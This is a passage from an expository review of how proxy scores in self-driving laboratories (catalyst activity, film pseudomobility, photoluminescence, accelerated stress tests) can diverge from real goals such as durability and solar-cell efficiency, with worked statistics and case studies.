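The number of experiments roughly indicates selection pressure, meaning how strongly a search favors high scores. For random search, Adesiji and colleagues define the typical best score y after n experiments by F(y)^n = ½, where F(y) is the share of the search space that scores below y. Thus 20 random experiments typically reach the top 3.4% of the space, 100 reach the top 0.7% and 1,000 reach the top 0.07%. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* describes a chemistry campaign of up to 192 reactions, run in 24 loops of eight over four days. A random search with 192 reactions would typically reach the top 0.4%.

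A closed loop, however, uses earlier results to choose its next experiments. Across the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the median loop needed a sixth as many experiments as its reference strategy to reach the same score, so 100 guided experiments may apply about as much selection as 600 random ones. The advantage can be much larger. *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* reports a simulation of the Ada robot's work on palladium films in which fewer than 100 guided samples outperformed 10,000 random ones. That simulation had no noise, and adding noise reduced the advantage but didn't eliminate it.

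Guidance also affects which errors the search finds. A stray voltage spike is unlikely to recur when the algorithm tries a similar recipe, so the surrogate model has no pattern to learn. But if a certain ingredient makes films spread past the edge of their discs, similar recipes will give similarly inflated readings. The surrogate model will fit that pattern as it would any other, and the algorithm will propose more recipes of the same kind. A guided campaign of 100 recipes could therefore find an error that appears in only one random recipe in 4,000.

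The width of the search space can matter more than the number of experiments. In the bell-curve model, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the best score by only about 50%. In the trade-off model, a team that restricts a to between 0 and 2 can run 1,000 experiments safely, because the highest rate in that range also gives the highest output. A team that allows a to range from 0 to 6 and runs just five random experiments will find a best rate of about 5, where output is 44% below the peak. Teams often use robots to search a wider range, and this may well be worth the risk, but a proxy that people validated on familiar recipes then has to work on unfamiliar ones.

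### What replicates and shrinkage repair

The most familiar remedy for noise is to repeat the measurement. To see what this achieves, divide the error into a random part with variance r², which is different each time, and a repeatable part with variance b², which stays with the recipe or the machine. After k repeats the variance of the averaged error is

s² = b² + r²/k.

If r² = 0.64 and b² = 0.36, then s = 1 for single measurements. Measuring each of 100 films four times raises the winner's expected true value from 1.8 to 2.0. More repeats cannot raise it above 2.15, because averaging does not reduce the repeatable part of the error.

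Repeats also leave fewer measurements for new films. If the team can make only 100 measurements, testing 25 films four times each gives a winner worth 1.6, which is worse than testing 100 films once each. It would do better to test most films once and repeat only the leaders. This calculation applies to random search. Volk and Abolhasani warn that in many cases high throughput cannot make up for imprecise experiments, since noise also slows an algorithm's progress through the search space.

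Evidence from automated equipment suggests that the repeatable part can be the larger one. In *Noise-aware optimization in nominally identical manufacturing and measuring systems*, Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2026) studied three 3D printers of the same brand and model, with close serial numbers. Their earlier work had found variation of up to 3% within one printer and up to 11% between printers. In the new study, they tested 25 combinations of settings three times each on every printer and weighed the printed objects. The weight distributions from the three printers hardly overlapped.

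They then used Bayesian optimization to bring the printed weight close to its target. When the algorithm optimized each printer separately, the deviations quickly approached zero. When it pooled the data, deviations persisted on individual printers. These measurements are evidence that differences between machines can mislead an optimizer. However, the target weight was itself the objective, so the study does not show a proxy diverging from a more distant goal. Averaging nine prints on one machine would reduce a random scatter of 3% to 1%, but would not reduce an 11% offset between machines.

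The recipe can be uncertain too. *Golem* (2021) points out that optimization campaigns typically assume experimental conditions are exact, although dispensers and thermostats add random errors. A high reading may therefore come from a slightly different recipe than the one recorded. Repeating the whole experiment, including the dispensing, would expose this error, but remeasuring the same finished sample would not.

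The other common remedy, shrinkage, pulls each reading toward the average, more strongly when the reading is noisier. In the bell-curve model, it replaces m with m/(1 + s²), which removes the optimizer's curse if the team knows s. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian adjustment of this type. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another for companies that test many versions of a product and launch the ones that seem to work.

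If all films have the same s, shrinkage corrects the reported scores without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking when some readings are noisier than others. A film that reads 3 with s = 2 has an expected value of 0.6, while one that reads 2 with s = 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6. *Decision System Engineering* notes that a cutoff on raw scores admits too many candidates from the noisier group.

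Shrinkage also helps inside the optimization loop. The expected-improvement formula compares each prediction with f*, the best result so far. If f* is one lucky reading, the algorithm will undervalue real improvements that fall short of it, and *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports that the formula can become very unstable. A common fix is to use the surrogate model's own estimate of the best value, which draws on neighboring results. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) calls this reasonable but finds that it can underperform when noise is high. For the final choice, *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends picking the candidate with the best model estimate and then independently re-evaluating it, because even that candidate's original reading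 may be too high.

Independently remeasuring the winner takes little extra work and removes the selection bias from its reported score, but neither repeats nor shrinkage can correct a trade-off between the score and the goal. In the catalyst example, a thousand measurements would confirm that the fastest catalyst has a rate of 6. Shrinkage might reduce the estimate to 5.8, but that catalyst would still rank first, even though its output is less than half that of one with a rate of 2.

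## Catalysts optimized for activity and tested for durability later

Researchers looking for catalysts that split water in acid face this trade-off between speed and lifetime in practice. In an electrolyzer, hydrogen forms at one electrode and oxygen at the other, and the oxygen reaction is much slower. Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts in theory. The overpotential is the extra voltage an electrode needs to pass a given current, so a more active catalyst has a lower overpotential. The standard catalyst for the oxygen reaction in acid is iridium oxide, which is scarce and expensive. Cheaper metals such as manganese and cobalt tend to dissolve into the acid as ions.

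Running every candidate until it fails would take too long, so electrochemists use accelerated stress tests, which repeatedly raise and lower the current or voltage to speed up wear so that it takes only minutes or hours. These tests are useful only if fast wear resembles slow wear, and lifetime can depend heavily on the conditions. *Navigating the unknown with AI* (Jenewein, Torresi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a manganese oxide that ran for 400 hours at 10 milliamperes per square centimeter but only 8 hours at 100.

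### Why active sites dissolve

To make oxygen from water, a catalyst must first bind fragments of the water molecule to its surface. *Finding the Pareto front for high-entropy-alloy catalysts* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) links this binding to degradation. Nickel, cobalt and iron bind oxygen readily, which makes them good active sites but also prone to oxidize and dissolve. Gold helps stabilize the structure but adds few active sites.

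Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 545 experiments, comparing each catalyst's activity with the time it took to lose 10% of that activity. Because papers report stability in different ways, the team estimated this time by fitting three decay curves. With all three curves, the best catalysts showed a trade-off between activity and stability.

This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems. The outer edge of any scatter of points slopes downward, because a catalyst that was both more active and more stable than another would replace it on the edge. Journals also seldom publish catalysts that are both slow and short-lived, and leaving those out would make activity and stability look opposed even if they were unrelated. The chemical argument is a better reason to expect a trade-off.

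The trade-off has exceptions. Jenewein and colleagues cite work in which adding manganese to a cobalt oxide made it last about a hundred times longer in acid with no loss of activity. A search based only on activity would not favor the longer-lived version.

### A stability score from 120 short cycles

Jenewein and colleagues tried to optimize mixed oxides of cobalt, manganese, antimony, tin and titanium for activity and stability together. A pipetting robot mixed the inks, a furnace turned the dried droplets into oxides, and an automated flow cell moved from spot to spot to test them. The loop was closed in the broad sense that a Bayesian algorithm proposed compositions in batches of 15 and scientists made and screened them.

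Each test took about five minutes. The cell held the current at 1 milliampere per square centimeter for 20 seconds and recorded the overpotential as the activity score. It then switched the current between 0 and 1 milliampere for 120 cycles, with one-second holds, and recorded the overpotential again. The stability score was the change between the two readings, with lower scores being better. The team kept the current low because faster oxygen production would have filled the cell with bubbles.

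The algorithm searched for a Pareto front, so the team didn't have to choose a weight for stability. After the starting batch and three more rounds, the team had tested 60 of 1,001 possible compositions, and the algorithm's next suggestions were very similar to one another. The measurements took 15 hours, compared with an estimated 250 hours for the whole set.

The most active mixture on the front was 90% manganese and 10% cobalt, counting only the metals. Its overpotential rose by about 10 millivolts during the stress test. Oddly, mixtures containing titanium had a lower overpotential after the test than before. More titanium strengthened this effect but made the catalyst less active. For comparison, the team also tested iridium oxide, the industry's standard catalyst, and its overpotential hardly changed. Taken at face value, the scores therefore ranked manganese–titanium oxides as more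 stable than iridium oxide.

### A catalyst that improved while it dissolved

The team ran two more tests on a mixture of 70% manganese and 30% titanium to investigate this result. The first measured its Tafel slope, the extra voltage needed to raise the current tenfold. The slope depends mainly on how well each active site works, while the overpotential also depends on the number of sites.

Suppose the slope is 100 millivolts and corrosion doubles the surface area. Each site now carries half the current, so the overpotential falls by

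100 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 30 millivolts,

although no site has improved. In the real sample, the overpotential fell after the stress test but the Tafel slope rose, which suggests that the sites were working less well. Jenewein and colleagues proposed that dissolution had roughened the surface and exposed more of them.

In the second test, which lasted about three hours, the equipment repeated a fixed routine up to 19 times. Each round included voltage sweeps to estimate the surface area, a 30-second hold to measure activity, and 80 stress cycles. During the routine, a mass spectrometer measured the metal in the acid flowing off the sample.

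For about seven rounds, manganese dissolved, the estimated area grew and the overpotential fell. Manganese loss during the holds then slowed, possibly because titanium was stabilizing what remained. But manganese loss during the stress cycles kept increasing, and the catalyst stopped working altogether sometime between rounds 14 and 17.

The original screening test ran for 120 cycles, equivalent to one and a half of these rounds, so it ended while the catalyst was still improving as it dissolved. Even a test four times as long would probably have recorded an improvement.

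Jenewein and colleagues call the change in overpotential "a proxy metric for stability", though they don't describe the result as a Goodhart effect. The divergence affected the search. The titanium mixture was less active than the manganese–cobalt one, so only its stability score could have put it on the Pareto front. This is a case of measured divergence because the team that ran the search then measured something closer to the goal and found that the score had been misleading.

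But it doesn't fully meet the working test for a Goodhart effect, because only one composition went through the three-hour test. Without the same data on the manganese–cobalt mixture and on some that the algorithm passed over, nobody can tell whether mixtures with better stability scores fail sooner. The titanium mixture may even last longer than the rest. The longer test also included a source of damage that the screening test lacked. Manganese dissolved fastest between rounds, when the equipment changed modes and the voltage dropped suddenly.

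The negative score looked strange enough to prompt an investigation. If roughening had exactly offset the decay, the mixture would have scored zero, much like iridium oxide, and the problem might have gone unnoticed.

None of the cheaper oxides came close to replacing iridium oxide, whose overpotential was 180 millivolts lower than that of the mixtures on the front. If that gap persisted in a full cell running at about 1.8 volts, the cheaper catalysts would use roughly 10% more electricity. The gap is probably due to the five metals themselves, since even a perfect stability test would not have made any of the mixtures more active.

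### Searches scored on activity alone

*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, describes a wheeled robot with an arm that performed 688 experiments in eight days in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The experiments used a polymer that makes hydrogen when exposed to light. A Bayesian algorithm adjusted ten variables to increase the amount of hydrogen, and the best mixtures were about six times as active as the initial ones.

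The hydrogen yield depended on a sacrificial reagent, a chemical that the reaction uses up. When light strikes the polymer, it frees an electron that can help make hydrogen, and another substance has to supply a replacement. In full water splitting, water supplies it and gives off oxygen, but in the robot's experiments the amino acid cysteine did so instead.

If making each molecule of hydrogen uses up two cysteine molecules, making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 120 kilograms of cysteine. At the rate measured for the best mixture, its cysteine would run out in about 30 hours. The score didn't include the cost of the reagent or how long the mixture kept working.

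In a later test, Burger and colleagues compared the winning mixture with a control under a lamp that imitates sunlight. The winning mixture made hydrogen 5.6 times as fast, close to the 6.3-fold gain in the robot's search, so the improvement didn't depend on the robot's own light source. But it contained four times as much cysteine as the control. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra cysteine, and that part would not carry over to a process that splits water without it.

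The team also analyzed a mixture of the polymer and cysteine after five hours of light. Separate runs that tracked hydrogen output over time lasted about 80 minutes and used simpler mixtures than the winning one, so they can't show how long the winning mixture would last. The case illustrates the risk of an incomplete score, but it isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect, because the researchers knowingly chose cysteine even though a petrochemical reagent gave more hydrogen, and they didn't measure whether full water splitting got worse as the score rose.

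Searches among high-entropy alloys, which mix five or more metals in a disordered arrangement, raise a similar concern. There are so many possible recipes that a quick score is attractive. In *Exploring the Composition Space of High Entropy Alloy Nanoparticles*, Mints, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) searched mixtures of platinum, ruthenium, palladium, rhodium and gold for fuel cells. Carbon monoxide in hydrogen fuel blocks the surface of a platinum catalyst, so they scored each sample by the voltage at which it began to burn the gas off. The best of the 68 samples was the 32nd, and the algorithm increasingly chose mixtures rich in ruthenium.

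The researchers later measured the particles' actual composition and compared the results with quantum-mechanical calculations, but they reported no durability test. To count as surviving, a sample only had to oxidize hydrogen after burning off the carbon monoxide, and 21 of the first 25 samples did.

The calculations suggest why durability might matter here. The best-scoring catalysts tended to have surface sites that bind hydroxyl (OH) strongly, and ruthenium binds it much more strongly than the other four metals do. Zhang and colleagues associate a similar affinity for oxygen with dissolution. The risk of dissolution may be small in steady use, since the hydrogen side of a fuel cell normally runs at a much lower voltage than an electrode making oxygen, but only a durability test could settle it.

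### Putting cost and stability in the objective

*Discovering High Entropy Alloy Electrocatalysts in Vast Composition Spaces with Multiobjective Optimization* (Xu, Diesen and colleagues, 2024) points out that searching high-entropy alloys for activity alone often selects familiar two-metal mixtures. The team used a computer model to search for catalysts for oxygen reduction in fuel cells. In one five-metal system, the search for activity alone found an exceptionally active but expensive alloy. With cost as a second objective, the search also found alloys twice as active as platinum at about half the price.

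Xu and colleagues represented stability by mixing entropy, which indicates how strongly disorder favors keeping the metals in a single mixed phase:

ΔS = −R Σ cᵢ ln cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the share of metal i and R is the gas constant. An equal mixture of five metals scores 13.4 joules per mole per kelvin, while an equal mixture of two scores 5.8. The formula uses only the shares, so five metals in the same proportions get the same score whether or not they dissolve easily. *Revisiting necessity of high-entropy electrocatalysts* describes an alloy of iridium, iron, cobalt, nickel and copper that, despite its high mixing entropy, loses much of its cheaper metal in acid and ends up with a shell rich in iridium.

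Plenge and Rossmeisl (2025), in *Multi-Objective Catalyst Discovery in HEA Composition Spaces*, optimized for activity, cost and stability, but measured stability by predicted dissolution instead. Their Pareto front for the same reaction consisted of low-entropy alloys, mostly of silver, gold, copper, palladium and platinum. An objective that rewards mixing entropy would push the search away from such alloys. The two studies also used different activity models and sets of metals, so the difference in results may not be due to the stability proxy alone, but the comparison suggests that the choice of proxy can decide which alloys look best.

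Zhang and colleagues computed another Pareto front for making oxygen from water. Their algorithm favored alloys made mostly of gold or silver with a small amount of copper or palladium. They measured stability by the energy change when an alloy decomposes in neutral water at 1.23 volts. This indicates whether decomposition is energetically favorable, but not how fast it happens. A working electrode also has to operate at a higher voltage, because 1.23 volts is only the minimum at which oxygen production becomes possible. *Electrochemical Dissolution* (2024) notes that few methods can predict whether these alloys will survive under reaction conditions, so laboratory tests of the alloys the algorithm favored would be especially useful.

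The robotic platform CRESt included cost in a search that used physical experiments. *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform made more than 900 compositions and ran about 3,500 tests in three months. It found an eight-metal catalyst with 9.3 times the cost-specific performance of palladium. A ratio like this can improve because performance rises or cost falls, so performance must also be checked separately. The catalyst also delivered high power in a working fuel cell with a quarter of the usual precious metal, and that test is much closer to the goal than a reading from a small test electrode. Peng and colleagues don't give the catalyst's lifetime.

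### Measuring the metal that dissolves

Measuring dissolved metal can reveal damage that an activity reading misses, as it did for the manganese–titanium oxide. In *Gaussian-Process-Enhanced High-Throughput Workflows for Electrocatalyst Discovery*, Przybysz, Thelen and colleagues (2025) combine such measurements, taken while the catalyst runs, with statistical models to study iridium–cobalt–titanium oxides. They warn that instability can affect the activity trends seen in fast screening.

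Automation is making these tests more practical. *Automated monitoring of electrocatalyst corrosion as a function of electrochemical history* (Jenewein, Kan and colleagues, 2024) describes 36 experiments on platinum, completed in about 72 hours of automated operation. The equipment cycled each sample between a different pair of voltages, and a robot drew off small amounts of liquid to be analyzed for metal. Platinum dissolved noticeably only when the upper voltage exceeded 1.1 volts, and adding phosphoric acid sped up the loss. The team did not use an algorithm to choose these experiments but hopes to have one choose both alloys and test conditions in future.

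Dissolved metal is still a proxy for durability, because a film can flake off or stop conducting without releasing many ions. In the three-hour test of the manganese–titanium oxide, dissolution fell almost to zero once the catalyst had failed, so a late dissolution reading alone would have made the catalyst look stable. Measuring activity as well as dissolution avoids that mistake.

### When durability tests can wait

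The case for screening for activity first is that most candidates are useless and a quick test can eliminate them. Titanium oxide, for example, survives well in acid but is a poor catalyst for making oxygen. Jenewein and colleagues note that high-throughput screens usually spend only a few seconds on each sample. Testing all 1,001 of their possible compositions for three hours each would take about 125 days on one instrument, while testing a shortlist of 20 would take two and a half days.

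This approach works if the shortlist still contains durable candidates, which depends on how strongly activity and lifetime conflict and how the team picks the shortlist. Suppose a team has 1,000 catalysts and needs one whose lifetime is in the top 10%. The table gives the chance that a shortlist of 20 contains at least one such catalyst, assuming that activity and the logarithm of lifetime follow bell curves.

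| Correlation between activity and lifetime | The 20 most active | 20 chosen at random from the more active half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| −0.3 | 31% | 70% |
| −0.7 | less than 0.1% | 19% |

If activity and lifetime are unrelated, the 20 most active catalysts should last as long, on average, as the original 1,000. With a correlation of −0.3, that shortlist will probably contain no catalyst that lasts long enough, even though 100 of the original 1,000 do. With a correlation of −0.7, it will almost certainly contain none. A later durability test, however accurate, can't find a durable catalyst in a shortlist that has none.

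Choosing at random from the more active half improves the odds because it treats activity as a minimum requirement rather than a quantity to maximize. It also gives up some activity, so it makes sense only when the team can say how much activity is enough. The rate-and-lifetime model described earlier supports the same approach, since total output in that model peaks at a moderate rate.

Selecting for activity first is harder to undo in a closed loop, because the activity results determine which catalysts get made. A team that makes all 1,000 catalysts can return to the less active ones if its first shortlist fails. In the search by Mints and colleagues, the later rounds contained mostly ruthenium-rich mixtures, so anyone later looking for a durable alloy with less ruthenium would have had few samples to test. Testing several of the initial random samples for durability would show whether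 the most active candidates tend to fail first, early enough for the team to change the objective.

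## Solar cells and thin films: quick optical and electrical measures

Solar cells take even longer to prove durable than catalysts do. Silicon panels degrade only moderately over three decades, and a rival has to last about as long. One candidate is the perovskite cell, which absorbs light with a crystalline film that laboratories can make from liquid ink. *Quantifying Perovskite Solar Cell Degradation via Machine Learning* (Barletta, Ternes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record efficiency of these cells, the share of light energy they turn into electricity, rose from about 3.8% in 2009 to over 27%. Evidence of their stability typically covers about a thousand hours under standard stress tests, although some cells have run for several thousand.

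A perovskite cell is a stack of thin layers. Light frees electrons in the perovskite and leaves behind holes, gaps that behave like positive charges. One neighboring layer carries away the electrons, another the holes, and electrodes collect the current. A robot can make and measure a single film fairly quickly, but a finished cell needs all the layers, and the metal electrode usually requires a vacuum chamber. Sonneveld, Bloem and Ehrler (2026) say in *Closed-Loop Perovskite Optimization via High-Throughput Optical Proxy Metrics* that completing and testing whole cells would slow their optimization loop, so they measure each film with light instead.

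Some laboratories also automate work on finished cells, and pv magazine reports that one robotic platform has made and tested 50,764 of them. Aging is harder to speed up. Eight consecutive rounds of 1,100 hours each would take about a year.

### How Ada calculated pseudomobility

In *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019) used the robot Ada to optimize the layer that carries holes, which consists mainly of the organic material spiro-OMeTAD. A cobalt compound, the dopant, creates holes by removing electrons from some of the spiro-OMeTAD molecules.

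The team wanted to maximize hole mobility, which is how fast holes move in an electric field of a given strength. Measuring it properly usually requires a multilayer device, so the team estimated it from two readings of a bare film. A four-point probe passed a tiny current through the film to measure its conductance, G. A spectrometer measured the film's absorbance, A, at a wavelength of 500 nanometers, where molecules that have lost an electron absorb light. If p is the number of holes per unit of volume, μ is their mobility and t is the film's thickness, then

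G ∝ p · μ · t and A ∝ p · t,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the first by the second cancels both p and t:

pseudomobility = G / A ∝ μ.

The cancellation assumes that holes carry nearly all the current and that every molecule that has lost an electron contributes one mobile hole. It also assumes that nothing else absorbs much light at 500 nanometers and that the film is smooth enough not to scatter much light. Finally, it assumes that few molecules lose a second electron, so the formula holds only up to about one dopant molecule per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD.

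If these assumptions fail, pseudomobility can rise without the holes moving faster. Ions from the dopant might carry some of the current and raise G. Some holes might also stay stuck beside the dopant, and a recipe that freed more of them would raise G without changing A.

A falsely low absorbance reading also raises the score, as happened in the first of Ada's two runs. A brief power failure upset the spectrometer's calibration, and one film's absorbance was measured as 0.044 when similar films measured about 0.16. Its pseudomobility was 2,600 nanosiemens, 3.5 times the best valid score in that run. MacLeod and colleagues excluded the value from their analysis. A loop that accepted such a value automatically would rank an ordinary recipe far above all the others tested so far.

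### The films that survived the heat

Ada made 35 films in each run, with its algorithm adjusting the amount of dopant and the heating time. MacLeod and colleagues report that both runs converged on about 0.4 dopant molecules per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and 75 seconds of heating. Their data look more like a plateau than a peak. In the second run, eight films scored between 701 and 748, although their dopant ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.47 and their heating times from 34 to 70 seconds.

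Scores drop abruptly at the edge of the plateau. In the first run, a film with a dopant ratio of 0.40 scored 734 after 76 seconds of heating, while one with almost the same ratio scored 98 after 92 seconds. Photographs showed that heating made films with a moderate amount of dopant dewet, or pull apart on the glass.

Unexpectedly, films with much more dopant resisted this. At a dopant ratio near 1, films still conducted after more than 200 seconds in a furnace that reached 165 °C, whereas films with half as much dopant scored zero. In the second run, the algorithm clustered its early experiments among these heat-resistant films, then moved to recipes that scored three to five times as high. The researchers examined the photographs to find out why it had first concentrated on those films.

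Pseudomobility did not reward heat resistance beyond what a film needed to survive its own preparation, so the search moved away from the more heat-resistant films. This is a warning, not evidence of a Goodhart effect, because 165 °C is far hotter than a solar panel gets and the team measured films rather than aged cells. The loop made the finding possible by trying longer heating and more dopant than most studies had.

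High mobility may not make the best layer, because a solar cell needs the layer to carry current, and that depends on the number of holes as well as their speed. The top film in the second run scored 748 and had a conductance of 89 nanosiemens. Another scored 734 but had a conductance of 133 nanosiemens, so it carried current about 50% better. But MacLeod and colleagues warn that too much dopant can make it harder for holes to enter the layer from the perovskite, so only finished cells could show which film is better.

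### Why a bright film can make a good cell

Many perovskite loops use photoluminescence, the light a film emits after absorbing light. The absorbed light frees electrons, and each one eventually falls back into a hole unless the cell collects it first. When an electron falls back, it either emits light or loses its energy as heat, often at a defect in the crystal. A brighter film therefore tends to have fewer defects.

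Fewer defects also mean a higher voltage, because more charge builds up in the film before it is lost. If Y is the share of absorbed photons that the film re-emits, raising it from Y₁ to Y₂ raises the cell's open-circuit voltage, the voltage when no current flows, by up to

ΔV = (kT/q) ln(Y₂/Y₁).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 25.7 millivolts, so a tenfold increase in Y adds about 59 millivolts.

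Efficiency also depends on the current and on the fill factor, which falls when the cell has high internal resistance or leaks current. Photoluminescence from a bare film can't reveal resistance in the other layers, a poor electrical contact or a short circuit through a pinhole. It can also rise without the cell improving. A rougher surface may let more light escape without removing any defects. If the film already touches a charge-carrying layer, a barrier between the two will keep charges in the film, which makes the film brighter but the cell less efficient.

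*Optimizing Perovskite Thin-Film Parameter Spaces with Machine Learning-Guided Robotic Platform* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this proxy carries over to solar cells. A robot, SPINBOT, coated glass with perovskite films and measured each film's brightness and how evenly its brightness and color were spread. The team tested 61 combinations of settings in five steps, then ran eight rounds of Bayesian optimization, which produced brighter and more even films. They built solar cells from the best recipes and compared them with cells made entirely by hand.

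| Best cell from each method | Voltage (V) | Current (mA/cm²) | Fill factor | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 1.07 | 23.5 | 77% | 19.4% |
| Robot, step by step | 1.10 | 23.7 | 80% | 21.0% |
| Robot, Bayesian optimization | 1.13 | 24.5 | 78% | 21.6% |

The proxy transferred well. Voltage accounts for about half of the efficiency gain from the first row to the last, as one would expect if the brighter films had fewer defects. Between the second and third rows, the fill factor fell slightly while efficiency rose. But each row shows only the best cell of its group, so small differences may be due to chance.

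The team also aged unsealed cells at 60–65 °C in nitrogen, under lamps about 83% as intense as standard sunlight. The cells retained 90% of their initial efficiency after 1,100 hours and 85% after 1,570. This was a proper confirmation test because the loop had never selected for cell efficiency or lifetime. But Zhang and colleagues reported aging only for cells made with the optimized procedure. Without aged cells from dimmer films for comparison, the result can't show how selecting for brightness affected the cells' lifetime, if at all.

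Photoluminescence doesn't always predict efficiency. Cakan, Oberholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian optimization and prediction of the durability of triple-halide perovskite thin films*, made cells from a grid of perovskite compositions and found only limited correlations between the films' photoluminescence and the cells' performance. They concluded that the quality of the perovskite wasn't limiting the cells. If the other layers cause most of the losses, a brighter film barely improves efficiency. Photoluminescence could also become a poor predictor late in a successful campaign, once the search has removed most of the defects it can detect.

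### Efficiency in the loop, stability at the end

More recent work has produced much better cells. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells*, used machine learning and quantum-mechanical modeling to find a molecule that repairs defects at the perovskite's surface. An automated platform then used Bayesian optimization to refine the manufacturing process. The best cells reached 27.22% efficiency and kept 98.7% of their initial efficiency after 1,200 hours of operation.

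The loop appears to have optimized only the first of these numbers. A talk on the work, *Autonomous Closed-Loop Discovery and Reproducible Manufacturing for High-Performance Perovskite Solar Cells*, describes the platform as refining "processing conditions and device performance". Both accounts present stability as a result, not as something the algorithm tried to raise. Measuring performance on finished devices removes much of the uncertainty about whether a good film makes a good cell. The 1,200-hour test provides separate evidence that the gain in efficiency didn't come with rapid failure.

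The test doesn't show that the cells would last for decades. It uses continuous light and an inert atmosphere, without the added heat of SPINBOT's test. A sunny site receives the equivalent of about 1,800 hours of full sunlight a year, or 45,000 hours in 25 years. If the cells kept losing 1.3% of their remaining efficiency every 1,200 hours, they would retain about 61% after 25 years. The true figure could be higher or lower, because cells rarely degrade at a constant rate.

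Retention, the efficiency at a given time divided by the efficiency at the start of the test, can mislead even when the measurements are accurate. Barletta and colleagues note that critics fault this ratio because the starting value can hide earlier degradation. If a cell drops from 24% to 20% efficiency before the test and then to 19.8% during it, its retention is 99%, although it has lost over a sixth of its original efficiency. Perovskite cells can also partly or almost fully recover from some losses in the dark.

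Sonneveld and colleagues are trying to build a single optical proxy for both efficiency and stability. They combine maps of photoluminescence and absorption with measurements of how the film's glow fades and how it responds to flickering light. These readings are meant to capture the movement of ions as well as electrons, and moving ions contribute to degradation. In a first demonstration, their automated loop adjusted 20 settings over 300 samples and improved film quality. The team has not yet reported how well the combined proxy predicts the lifetime of finished cells.

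Some evidence suggests that luminescence carries information about aging. Barletta and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate from luminescence images how much of its efficiency a cell had retained, and found that overall changes in brightness held most of the predictive information. But their network compared each aging cell with images of the same cell when new. Sonneveld and colleagues have a harder task because they need to predict aging from a newly made film.

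### Making durability the target

Cakan and colleagues built durability into the objective. They searched for mixtures of iodine, bromine and chlorine that would keep a perovskite stable in light and heat. Each sample spent 800 hours at 85 °C under light as strong as full sun, and a camera photographed it every 20 minutes. Perovskite that absorbs light well is dark and turns yellow as it breaks down, so the score was the change in darkness between the first and last photographs.

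Testing in batches made the long wait manageable. The team measured 15 compositions, used Bayesian optimization to choose 15 more, and found the same three durable regions as a grid of 80 compositions. The two batches still take 67 days, and the algorithm chooses only the second, so it has little chance to learn from its own choices.

Color is a sensible proxy for stability because a cell has failed once its perovskite turns yellow. It is less useful for ranking films that stay dark, since defects may multiply or contacts may corrode without a visible change. Cakan and colleagues describe a stable perovskite as necessary for a stable device and leave the comparison with finished cells to future work.

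They also tried to predict the color change from each film's composition and photoluminescence, including how the photoluminescence changed during one minute under light about four times as strong as sunlight. Over 500 random splits of the data, the model typically explained 68% of the variation in color change, and at best 81%. The typical figure is fairer, given the optimizer's curse. A loop that used these predictions would be much faster, but it would score films on an estimate of color change, which is itself only a proxy for a cell's lifetime.

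A loop that targets durability can still select for the wrong kind. Angello, Friday and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge*, searched for light-absorbing molecules that survive sunlight. They scored each molecule on how well its absorption matched the solar spectrum, multiplied by the time its absorption took to fall to 80% of its initial value. They tested the molecules dissolved in chlorobenzene to avoid the complications of making films. After they had tested 30 of 2,200 possible molecules, the average score of the top five had risen more than fivefold and leveled off.

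The team then worked out what limited the molecules' lifetime. Using models, it linked rapid decay to a group of high-energy states. Chlorobenzene, the solvent, has a state at almost the same energy, which suggested that it was absorbing energy and passing it to the molecules. Moving three of the molecules to toluene, a more stable solvent, improved their scores by 90–150%. Switching to decane, which can't pass on energy in this way, improved the scores by a further 10–100%.

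The score therefore measured resistance to the solvent as well as to sunlight. Molecules with more of the high-energy states gained more from the change of solvent, so some low-ranked ones might do better in a dry film, which contains little solvent. Angello and colleagues expect similar energy transfer in many materials with several components, so some of the loop's results may still apply to solar cells. Establishing a Goodhart effect would require film lifetimes, which they didn't measure.

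The review *Toward Self-Driven Autonomous Material and Device Acceleration Platforms (AMADAP)* describes a more complete test of a durability screen. A robotic platform screened 160 perovskite compositions for stability under light and heat, and the researchers built a cell from the best one. The unsealed cell retained 99% of its peak efficiency after 1,450 hours of continuous aging, so the screen worked at least well enough to find a composition that made a durable cell.

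### What a hot test says about a cool panel

All of these durability tests last for weeks, while a panel has to work for decades. Researchers often bridge the gap with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up a chemical reaction:

rate = B · exp(−E/(kT)).

B is a constant and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in use gives the acceleration factor:

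factor = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Temperatures are in kelvins, so 25 °C is 298 and 85 °C is 358. With E in electronvolts (eV), k is 0.0000862 eV per kelvin. The table shows how strongly the result depends on E.

| Activation energy | Acceleration from 25 °C to 85 °C | 800 hours at 85 °C equals, at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 eV | 14 times | 1.2 years |
| 0.57 eV | 41 times | 3.8 years |
| 0.70 eV | 96 times | 8.8 years |

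Cakan and colleagues give 40 as an example of a published acceleration factor relative to 25 °C, and stress that the factor depends on the cell's design, materials and manufacture. It also depends on the operating temperature, which is often well above 25 °C for panels in sunlight. At 45 °C, the middle row's factor falls from 41 to 10, and the same 800-hour test represents only 11 months.

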